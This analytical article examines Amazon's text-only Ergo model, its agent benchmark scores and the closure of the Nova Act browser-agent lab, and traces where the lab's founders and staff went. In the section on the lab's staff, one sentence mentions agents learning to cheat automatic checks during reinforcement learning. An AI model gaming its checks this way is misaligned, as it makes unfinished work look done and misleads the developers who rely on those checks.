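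Amazon also compared Ergo's base model with Kimi K2 Base, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ergo's training was about 19.6 times as efficient on code and 5.9 times as efficient on documents, measured by the computing power needed to reach the same error. Kimi K2 was an old model by December 2026, so the comparison favors Ergo. The much larger gain on code fits Amazon's aim of building a model for software engineering.

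These results suggest that FMR is good at pre-training, which was never the lab's speciality. The lab trained an existing Nova model to use a browser.

Amazon said it used a mix of chips, including its own Trainium processors, for post-training, according to Herrera, but that doesn't identify the training method. FMR very probably used reinforcement learning. Amazon describes Ergo as a model that explores a problem, checks its work and stops when the task is complete, and developers commonly use reinforcement learning to teach models to do this. The lab also trained Nova Act with reinforcement learning, but most companies that build agents use it too.

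### Results on agent work

Amazon compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models and five closed ones on 12 tests. The table shows the results most relevant to agents.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | Amazon |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | An independent public leaderboard |
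| AI SWE | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | Amazon, on its own tasks |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | Amazon, on its own tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 | Amazon, except for Opus 5.5 (public leaderboard) |

Amazon classes DeepSWE as a test of agentic coding, in which an agent typically reads a codebase, changes it, runs tests and fixes the errors. The score is the share of tasks that a model completes at the first attempt. Ergo scored higher than both closed models in the table.

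The results on AI SWE are very different. It belongs to FMR-Bench, a private set of tests that Amazon drew from its own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design. Amazon kept the data out of Ergo's training and considers these tests the most objective measure of how the model will do on customers' problems. Ergo completed 65.4% of the AI SWE tasks and Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%, so Ergo failed more than twice as often. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, deliberately or not, so the private test is probably the better guide to the gap between Ergo and the leading closed models.

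Amazon's tasks are a less reliable guide to how Ergo compares with other open-weight models. Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on them but loses to it on DeepSWE and, by a wide margin, on Terminal-Bench. Even if Amazon excluded the exact tasks from training, it may have trained Ergo on similar code from the same businesses, which would give Ergo an advantage over Kimi. KIberblick noted that Ergo scored 38 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

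Ultra Long Horizon is the most revealing test for an agent because it gives small errors the most time to accumulate. The results roughly follow the *pⁿ* formula that describes a browser agent's chances of finishing a booking. If each long task were equivalent to 3.75 AI SWE tasks in a row, all of which had to succeed, Ergo would complete 20% of the long tasks, Kimi 13% and GPT-6 Astra 45%, almost exactly what Amazon measured. Opus 5.5 did slightly better than this calculation predicts. Claude Fable 5.2 did far better, completing 72.6% of the long tasks compared with 78.7% on AI SWE. Perhaps it is unusually good at noticing and repairing its own mistakes, which the lab was trying to train Nova Act to do.

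According to Gillin, DeSantis said in his conference speech that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the newest closed models, but close, and ahead of the best from a few months earlier. Amazon's comparison largely supports the claim about earlier models. Ergo beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 of the 12 tests, though sometimes narrowly. Calling Ergo close to the newest models is fair for DeepSWE but not for long tasks, on which Fable 5.2 succeeded three and a half times as often.

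Ergo's advantages are speed and price. It took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per AI SWE task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The price difference is larger when failures are counted. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives about $2.16 per completed task for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi, assuming that the customer can recognise a failed task and that every attempt costs the same.

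Few outside results were available in the first days after the launch. Ergo had entered three public comparisons, including one for agents, but had no scores there yet, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Ergo Enters Three AI Testing Arenas With 1.1 Trillion Parameters* (2026).

### No screenshots and no screen test

The most obvious difference between Ergo and the lab's agent is that Ergo takes only text. TrustList's *Ergo launch* says this release doesn't accept images, screenshots or diagrams, and KIberblick also describes it as text-only. Amazon's Hugging Face page lists the model under "Text Generation" rather than the site's category for models that take both images and text. The capability tags in *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) include tools and reasoning but not images.

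This rules out the lab's usual method, in which the model uses a screenshot to choose where to click. Replacing Nova Act's model with Ergo would require rebuilding much of the agent.

Amazon's previous main models could read images. Amazon's technical report on Nova 2 describes all four models as "natively multimodal", meaning that they handled several kinds of input from the start. FMR may have left out this ability to save time, since it had less than a year between Abbeel's appointment and the release. It may also have judged that a programming model could manage without images, because code, error messages and test results are all text.

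None of the 12 published tests has a name associated with computer use, such as OSWorld, WebArena or REAL. Seven concern coding, three concern professional work, and two concern science and machine learning. The lack of such names adds little to the evidence that Amazon left the lab's main skill out of the model. A company that had just added that skill would normally want to show it off, but this model accepts only text and could not have taken a screenshot-based test.

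AutomationBench-AA tests office automation, which is what Adept and the lab were working on. But a text-only model scored 70.0, so most of the test cannot depend on looking at a screen. Agents must be able to do that work through software calls or a text version of the screen's contents, though the score doesn't show which they use.

The same is true of one of Amazon's demonstrations, in which Ergo sorted a weekend's worth of customer support e-mail from a single prompt. The task resembles the kind Adept worked on, but Ergo can't have done it by viewing an inbox on a screen.

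Ergo's results on professional work are also less impressive than its coding results. On GDPval-AA, it came sixth of eight open-weight models, scoring 86.2 in Amazon's own run, although most of the scores were close. On Briefcase-AA, an independent leaderboard that uses Elo ratings, it had 1,615 points and Opus 5.5 had 1,797. Under the usual Elo formula, Ergo would win about 26% of direct comparisons with Opus. A model that incorporated years of research on office tasks might have done better, but these tests may depend more on good writing and analysis than on skill with software.

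### Using a browser without seeing it

A text-only model can still operate a website if other software converts the page into text. For the rental-car booking, a program could read the page's code and send Ergo a numbered list of the fields and buttons. Item 12 might be the pick-up location and item 19 the search button. Ergo would reply with an instruction to click item 19, ordinary software would click it, and the next list would show the available cars.

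In the lab's line of work, the method goes back to Adept's ACT-1, and it means the model does not have to find the exact spot to click.

It fails when important information exists only in the picture, like the "sponsored" label that Mishra's agent missed. Ergo would miss such information on any page. It would also struggle with a map of rental branches drawn as a single image, or an old desktop program streamed to the user as video. Another model could describe these images to Ergo, but the description might omit the detail that mattered.

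Page code can also be long. If each page took 20,000 tokens, a 20-step booking would require 400,000 tokens of new text, which would cost 40 cents at Ergo's price of $1 per million input tokens. A three-minute booking with Nova Act costs about 24 cents. Trimming each page to 5,000 tokens would cut Ergo's cost to about 10 cents, plus a little for its replies and for rereading earlier pages. So Ergo could be a practical browser agent on well-built websites if the software that prepares the pages is good.

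Outside developers are free to try this, because the licence allows them to modify Ergo, build it into commercial products and train it further on their own data. Companies that host the model for others need a separate agreement with Amazon if their total revenue exceeds $20 million a year, according to KIberblick. Developers could also add image input by training a second component to convert pictures into a form that Ergo can process. Others have done this with earlier text models, though it would be expensive at Ergo's size.

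### Methods that could carry over

The argument that the agent research went into the frontier model unseen rests mainly on the lab's gyms, the copied websites and business programs in which Nova Act practised. Only the agent's view of a gym has to involve a screen, because the lab checked success in the database behind the page. That check works equally well whether the agent clicked "Send" in an e-mail program or called a function that sends e-mail.

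FMR could therefore have taken the lab's copy of a customer database, removed the visual interface and given Ergo a set of functions for searching and editing records. The lab had already written the tasks and the checks, which is the slow part. Such an environment would suit Ergo's intended work very well.

Other methods would need even less conversion. The lab selected tasks by difficulty and corrected for mismatches between training programs. Both methods work the same way whether the agent is booking a hotel or fixing code, and they become more useful as tasks get longer.

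FMR could have used the lab's work before the lab closed. Both teams had belonged to DeSantis's organization since December 2025, so they could have shared code and advice for months. The lab also published its training recipe in April 2026, while FMR was developing Ergo. Even a late transfer could have improved Ergo while leaving it text-only, because adding practice tasks during post-training is much easier than adding image input late in a project.

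All this makes an inheritance plausible but does not make it likely. Alibaba's Qwen team and its partners also trained agents on tasks with automatic checks, as did the developers of NorthCUA. FMR could have built such an environment itself or used an open collection. Software tests also provide ready-made checks, so a team working mainly on software engineering may have had little use for copies of travel sites.

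Because the methods are so common, even a detailed account of Ergo's reinforcement learning might not show whether it drew on the lab's research. If Amazon revealed that FMR had selected tasks of medium difficulty, the idea could have come from the lab or from many other places. A statement that FMR had used the lab's gyms would be much stronger evidence, as would tasks and code that clearly matched those in the gyms.

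Because Ergo's weights are open, researchers could also test it and several other open-weight models on text versions of websites, then compare each model's results with its coding scores. If Ergo did much better on the websites than its coding scores predicted, it was probably trained in environments like the lab's gyms. A result in line with its coding scores would be harder to interpret, since post-training on other tasks could have weakened the effect of such training.

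A good result would also need careful interpretation, because Ergo could be a capable web agent even if nobody at FMR ever used the lab's work. The lab's own agent got better at navigating websites after training on mathematics and code alone, and Ergo has been trained heavily on code. The same finding gives a reason Amazon might have expected a general model to pick up much of the specialist team's skill.

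### Abbeel and the lab's staff

The clearest personal link is Abbeel, who helped launch the lab and then led the team that built Ergo. The lab also planned from the start to combine language models with reinforcement learning, which is roughly how developers now build models like Ergo.

But Abbeel was a well-known specialist in reinforcement learning long before the lab existed. If Ergo's training reflects his ideas, he could have brought them from Berkeley or Covariant, his robotics company. His position made it easy for FMR to learn from the lab, but it doesn't show how much FMR learned.

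The insiders who told Business Insider that staff were moving to Abbeel's group were describing the retreat from Nova as a whole. The Nova teams had many more people who could move than the lab did, and those who had trained Nova's general models would have been a more obvious fit for a new base model than specialists in browser agents.

If former members of the lab worked on Ergo's post-training, that would be better evidence than any similarity of method, because much of the skill in this kind of training is practical. Someone who has spent a year finding out how agents cheat an automatic check can save a new team many failed runs. Still, a few such people could bring their experience to FMR and improve Ergo's training even if the lab's research on computer use had stopped.

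### Later versions

Amazon's model catalogue on Bedrock lists the current model as Ergo 1.0, so later versions may follow. By launch, Amazon had announced one addition, a faster mode called Ergo Turbo. It runs on a new chip system and produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 in the standard service. It was in limited preview, and Amazon had not yet set a price, according to TrustList.

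Extra speed would help an agent that works through text more than a browser agent, because the text agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and code between actions. At 400 tokens a second, a model takes a quarter of a second to write a 100-token decision to click a button, and the website may then take several seconds to load.

Image input would matter far more for the lab's line of research. If a later Ergo could read screenshots, Amazon could train it in the existing gyms without changing them and use it instead of the custom Nova 2 Lite in Nova Act. Its scores on complete browser tasks would show whether a general model can take over the lab's work. Until then, Amazon's newest model remains separate from Nova Act, its older browser agent, and cannot read screenshots as Nova Act does.

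## Which work ended, and where did the researchers go?

Amazon disbanded the lab but is not known to have cancelled any of the lab's unreleased projects by name. Even before the closure, there was little public evidence of work on two of the lab's founding aims, agents for whole desktops and agents for the physical world. A few of the researchers went to Meta, Databricks and a startup, and none is known to have joined FMR.

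### Desktops and code

The founders wanted agents that could handle complex workflows using computers, web browsers and code interpreters, which let a model run code it has written, according to *Amazon forms an AI agent-focused lab led by Adept’s co-founder*. The lab turned only the browser part into a product. *Amazon Onboards Adept* said the startup trained models to operate applications on local hardware, so desktop agents would have been a natural next step.

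Agents for desktop programs would also have been harder to build than web agents. Nova Act can read a web page's code as well as a screenshot, but many desktop programs offer no equivalent, so an agent has to rely much more on finding the right spot in a screenshot. The agent also has to manage files and switch between windows. After each practice attempt, the lab would have had to restore an entire virtual computer, not just the database behind a copied website.

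The lab's training recipe of April 2026 used the term "computer-use agents", which could include agents that work on desktops, but the experiments the lab described that spring used web pages. The founding announcement is therefore the last clear sign of a desktop project, which may never have got beyond a plan.

The lab's interest in code lasted longer. In May 2026 it released its tools for agents that inspect web applications they have written. Aditya Khandelwal spoke for Amazon AGI at the 2026 World's Fair, a conference run by AI Engineer. The title of his talk, *Agents, codebases, and teams*, suggests that it was about software development and not browser work. The organiser says its listings give speakers' employers at the time, so this one doesn't show where Khandelwal works now.

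### The physical world

The plans for physical agents appear mainly in job advertisements. In one, Amazon repeated the founders' interest in learned world models and physical agents. In another, it described using language models and reinforcement learning for reasoning, planning and world modelling in virtual and physical settings. Both advertisements describe Nova as recently introduced, so they probably date from the lab's first months.

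A learned world model is different from the gyms in which Nova Act practised. Engineers write a gym by hand, and the agent has to act in it to find out what happens. With a world model, it can compare the predicted results of several actions before taking any of them. In simplified form, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *E*[*V*(*s′*)], with *s′* drawn from *M*(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the current situation, *M* is the world model, *s′* is the situation it predicts, and *V* estimates how promising that situation is. A browser agent could use such a model to predict that clicking "Confirm" will charge the customer's card, and a robot could use one to predict that a box will tip over if pushed from the left. Robots have more to gain, because their trial and error is slow and can break things. But the predictions contain errors, which build up when an agent plans many steps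 ahead, much as wrong clicks do.

No robot demonstration or published result from this part of the lab's work has come to light. The last signs of the work that can be roughly dated are the advertisements and Amazon's description of agents at the launch of Nova Act in March 2025. On its careers page for the AGI organization, Amazon still invites applicants to build agents that act "in the digital and physical worlds", but does not mention the San Francisco lab. Another team may have taken over this aim, or the wording may just be old, since the page is undated and its news section promotes the Nova Act developer kit.

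Abbeel's change of job may have mattered more. When he helped found the lab, his title was Amazon Scholar, Robotics, according to Amazon's announcement. A year later he was running the team that built the company's base model. Amazon also has robots in its warehouses and could study physical agents there without the lab. News of the lab's own project has stopped, and it is unclear whether Amazon cancelled it, moved it or never properly started it.

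### Reinforcement learning

The lab's general research on reinforcement learning is much better documented. In his farewell post, Luan wrote that the lab had scaled up training recipes invented at Adept and "did new RL research", according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. The lab gave its talk on the solvability of training tasks at ICLR 2026 and was still publishing blog posts in late May.

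This programme needed a team to run the gyms and train models in them, so it most likely ended with the lab in July. Amazon very probably still uses reinforcement learning in FMR, but that doesn't mean the lab's unfinished experiments moved there.

CRN described the lab as working across San Francisco and Boston, but Amazon announced only the closure of its San Francisco AGI site. If the lab still had a Boston group in July, its members may have lost their jobs in the wider cuts, or the group may have continued under another name.

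### Luan and the other Adept founders

Luan announced his departure on LinkedIn in February 2026 and left at the end of the same week. He wrote that he could have taken on more areas at Amazon, but with AGI "so close" he wanted to spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities", GeekWire reported. He said he had "a bet for what's next" but did not describe it. Neither GeekWire nor CRN named anyone leaving with him.

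It is still unclear what David Luan has founded or joined since. GeekWire's page of stories about him listed no new company in July 2026, but founders often work for months before announcing anything, and he may have announced something later that year.

Four of the five Adept co-founders who joined Amazon had left by the time of Luan's exit. GeekWire traced them through their LinkedIn profiles.

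| Co-founder | Time at Amazon | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erich Elsen | Four months | Principal research scientist at Databricks, a data and AI company |
| Augustus Odena | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| Maxwell Nye | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| David Luan | Less than two years | Leaving for an undisclosed project |
| Kelsey Szot | Still there | Member of Amazon's AGI team |

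If Elsen's four months at Amazon began with the deal in June 2024, he left before Amazon announced the lab. Odena and Nye left around the time of the Nova Act preview or soon after, so most of the founders had no part in the paid service.

Luan also wrote that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". The known moves support only a small part of this. They put two people at Meta and one at Databricks, and the job titles don't show whether any of them works on computer use. The claim could still be true, because more than a dozen Adept hires had left Amazon by July and at least nine of them are not in the table. Others left Adept without ever joining Amazon. But a farewell post is a place for generous claims, and in the same one Luan put Nova Act at the top of the REAL ranking, where Stanford's collection of results has it eighth. (Rankings change,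 so both may have been right at different times.)

### Simulated customers

The best-documented new project from a former member of the lab is Primitive Labs, a San Francisco startup. Its chief executive, Rohit Talluri, worked on computer-use agents at the lab and helped launch Nova Act. According to GeekWire, he nearly left Amazon in 2025 to start a company, but the leadership persuaded him to work under Luan instead. Luan is now one of the startup's angel investors, though GeekWire does not say that he works there.

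Talluri's co-founders also came from Amazon, though not from the lab. Jean Farmer had worked on how the Nova models use software tools and on ways to test the resulting agents. Gabriel Fong had worked in marketing and sales at AWS.

Primitive Labs is building agents that use websites and apps as particular kinds of customers would, so that a company can find out how people may react to a new design before releasing it. Hertz and Amazon Leo did somewhat similar testing with Nova Act, but Hertz wanted to know whether its booking page worked, while a customer of Primitive Labs wants to know whether people would understand the page and finish the booking.

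That changes what counts as a good agent. Suppose a rental site hides the button for declining extra insurance, and 30% of hurried customers miss it. Nova Act should find the button every time, but a set of agents imitating those customers should miss it about 30% of the time, because a set that never missed it would be useless for judging the design. Talluri calls this measure behavioural fidelity, meaning how closely an agent's choices match real people's.

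The lab's automatic checks can't measure this alone. A database can show whether an agent booked the car, but not whether a tired parent with a small phone would have given up. For that, the startup needs data on what people do. It says its research draws on cognitive science, continual learning (in which a system keeps learning after its initial training) and memory systems modelled on human memory. It plans to publish some of this work and open-source part of it.

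By the summer of 2026 the company had raised an undisclosed amount in a round led by Speedrun, a programme run by the venture capital firm a16z. It had no revenue but was running private trials with large consumer-technology and e-commerce brands, and it planned a general release later in the year. GeekWire reported no measurements of how closely its agents matched real customers, so it is too early to say whether the approach works. Other startups are working on simulated users and automated interface tests.

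Talluri and his co-founders started the company before Amazon announced the July cuts, so it did not result from the closure. He can draw on his experience with Nova Act, but nothing suggests that the company uses Amazon's private code or models.

### The people who stayed until July

After Luan left, Bryan Silverthorn led the lab, according to AI Engineer. He already ran its research on training agent models. The Org's *Bryan Silverthorn* shows that he joined Adept in August 2023 and moved to Amazon in July 2024. Earlier, he co-founded Angaza, which made financial software to widen access to energy, and was its chief technology officer.

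It is not clear where Silverthorn went after the closure. The Org still describes him as an Amazon director, but such profiles can stay unchanged long after someone has left. The positions of Szot, Mishra and Jason Laster after February are just as uncertain. Mishra and Laster explained much of the lab's training method in public.

Several of the people who built the lab had already left by July, and others may have found new jobs inside Amazon, since GeekWire reported that affected employees could explore other roles. The Next Web's statement that month that "the people who built it are being let go" is therefore too broad.

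Millward reported that Amazon offered 90 days of pay and benefits, along with other help, to US employees affected by the AGI cuts, presumably including those at the lab. Amazon did not say how much severance employees would get or what they had to do to qualify.

People with agent experience had a reasonable chance of finding another job at Amazon. AWS was expanding several agent products and spending $1 billion to place engineers with businesses building agents. Someone who had spent a year making Nova Act work for customers would have been well suited to that programme. For those who wanted to stay in research, FMR was the obvious place to apply.

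No named member of the lab is known to have moved to FMR or AWS after the closure. Abbeel was already at FMR, which he had been running since December. But companies rarely announce internal moves below senior level, and people can take months to update their profiles. The best new evidence would be a statement from one of the researchers or a list of contributors to Ergo.

### What Amazon keeps

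An employer normally owns the code and models that its staff produce at work, so Amazon should still have the parameters of every Nova Act version, the training code, the gyms and the records of past experiments. If it kept all of this in usable order, it could train another browser agent without the people who built the first one.

Amazon should also have kept its licence for Adept's technology after the departures, because its agreement was with the company, not with Luan. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and it is unclear how long the licence lasts. The licence is non-exclusive, so a rival that hired former lab members could try to license the same technology from Adept, but the rival would have no right to what the lab later developed at Amazon.

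The researchers can take their skills almost anywhere, because California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. They still may not take confidential code or trade secrets with them. Like anyone else, they can use whatever the lab published, including the open-source developer kit and the advice in its blog posts.

Much of the rest is know-how that nobody wrote down. A researcher may remember which promising idea failed three times, or which copied website behaves oddly after a reset. Suppose one of the gyms wrongly rejects 5% of correct attempts. A perfect agent would score 95% there, and a new team might spend weeks trying to improve a model that already does every task correctly. Training in that gym would also discourage some correct attempts. Someone who had built the gym might recognise the problem in an afternoon.

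Gyms also go out of date as real websites change their calendars and sign-in pages, so someone has to keep updating the copies and the checks behind them. If nobody has done that since July, the collection is already a little less useful, and a team reviving it would have to repair it first.

In 2024 Amazon licensed Adept's technology and hired most of the people who had made it, evidently because it thought the technology was worth more with them. When Amazon closed the lab two years later, it kept the technology, but how much of the know-how it kept depends on how many of those people stayed.
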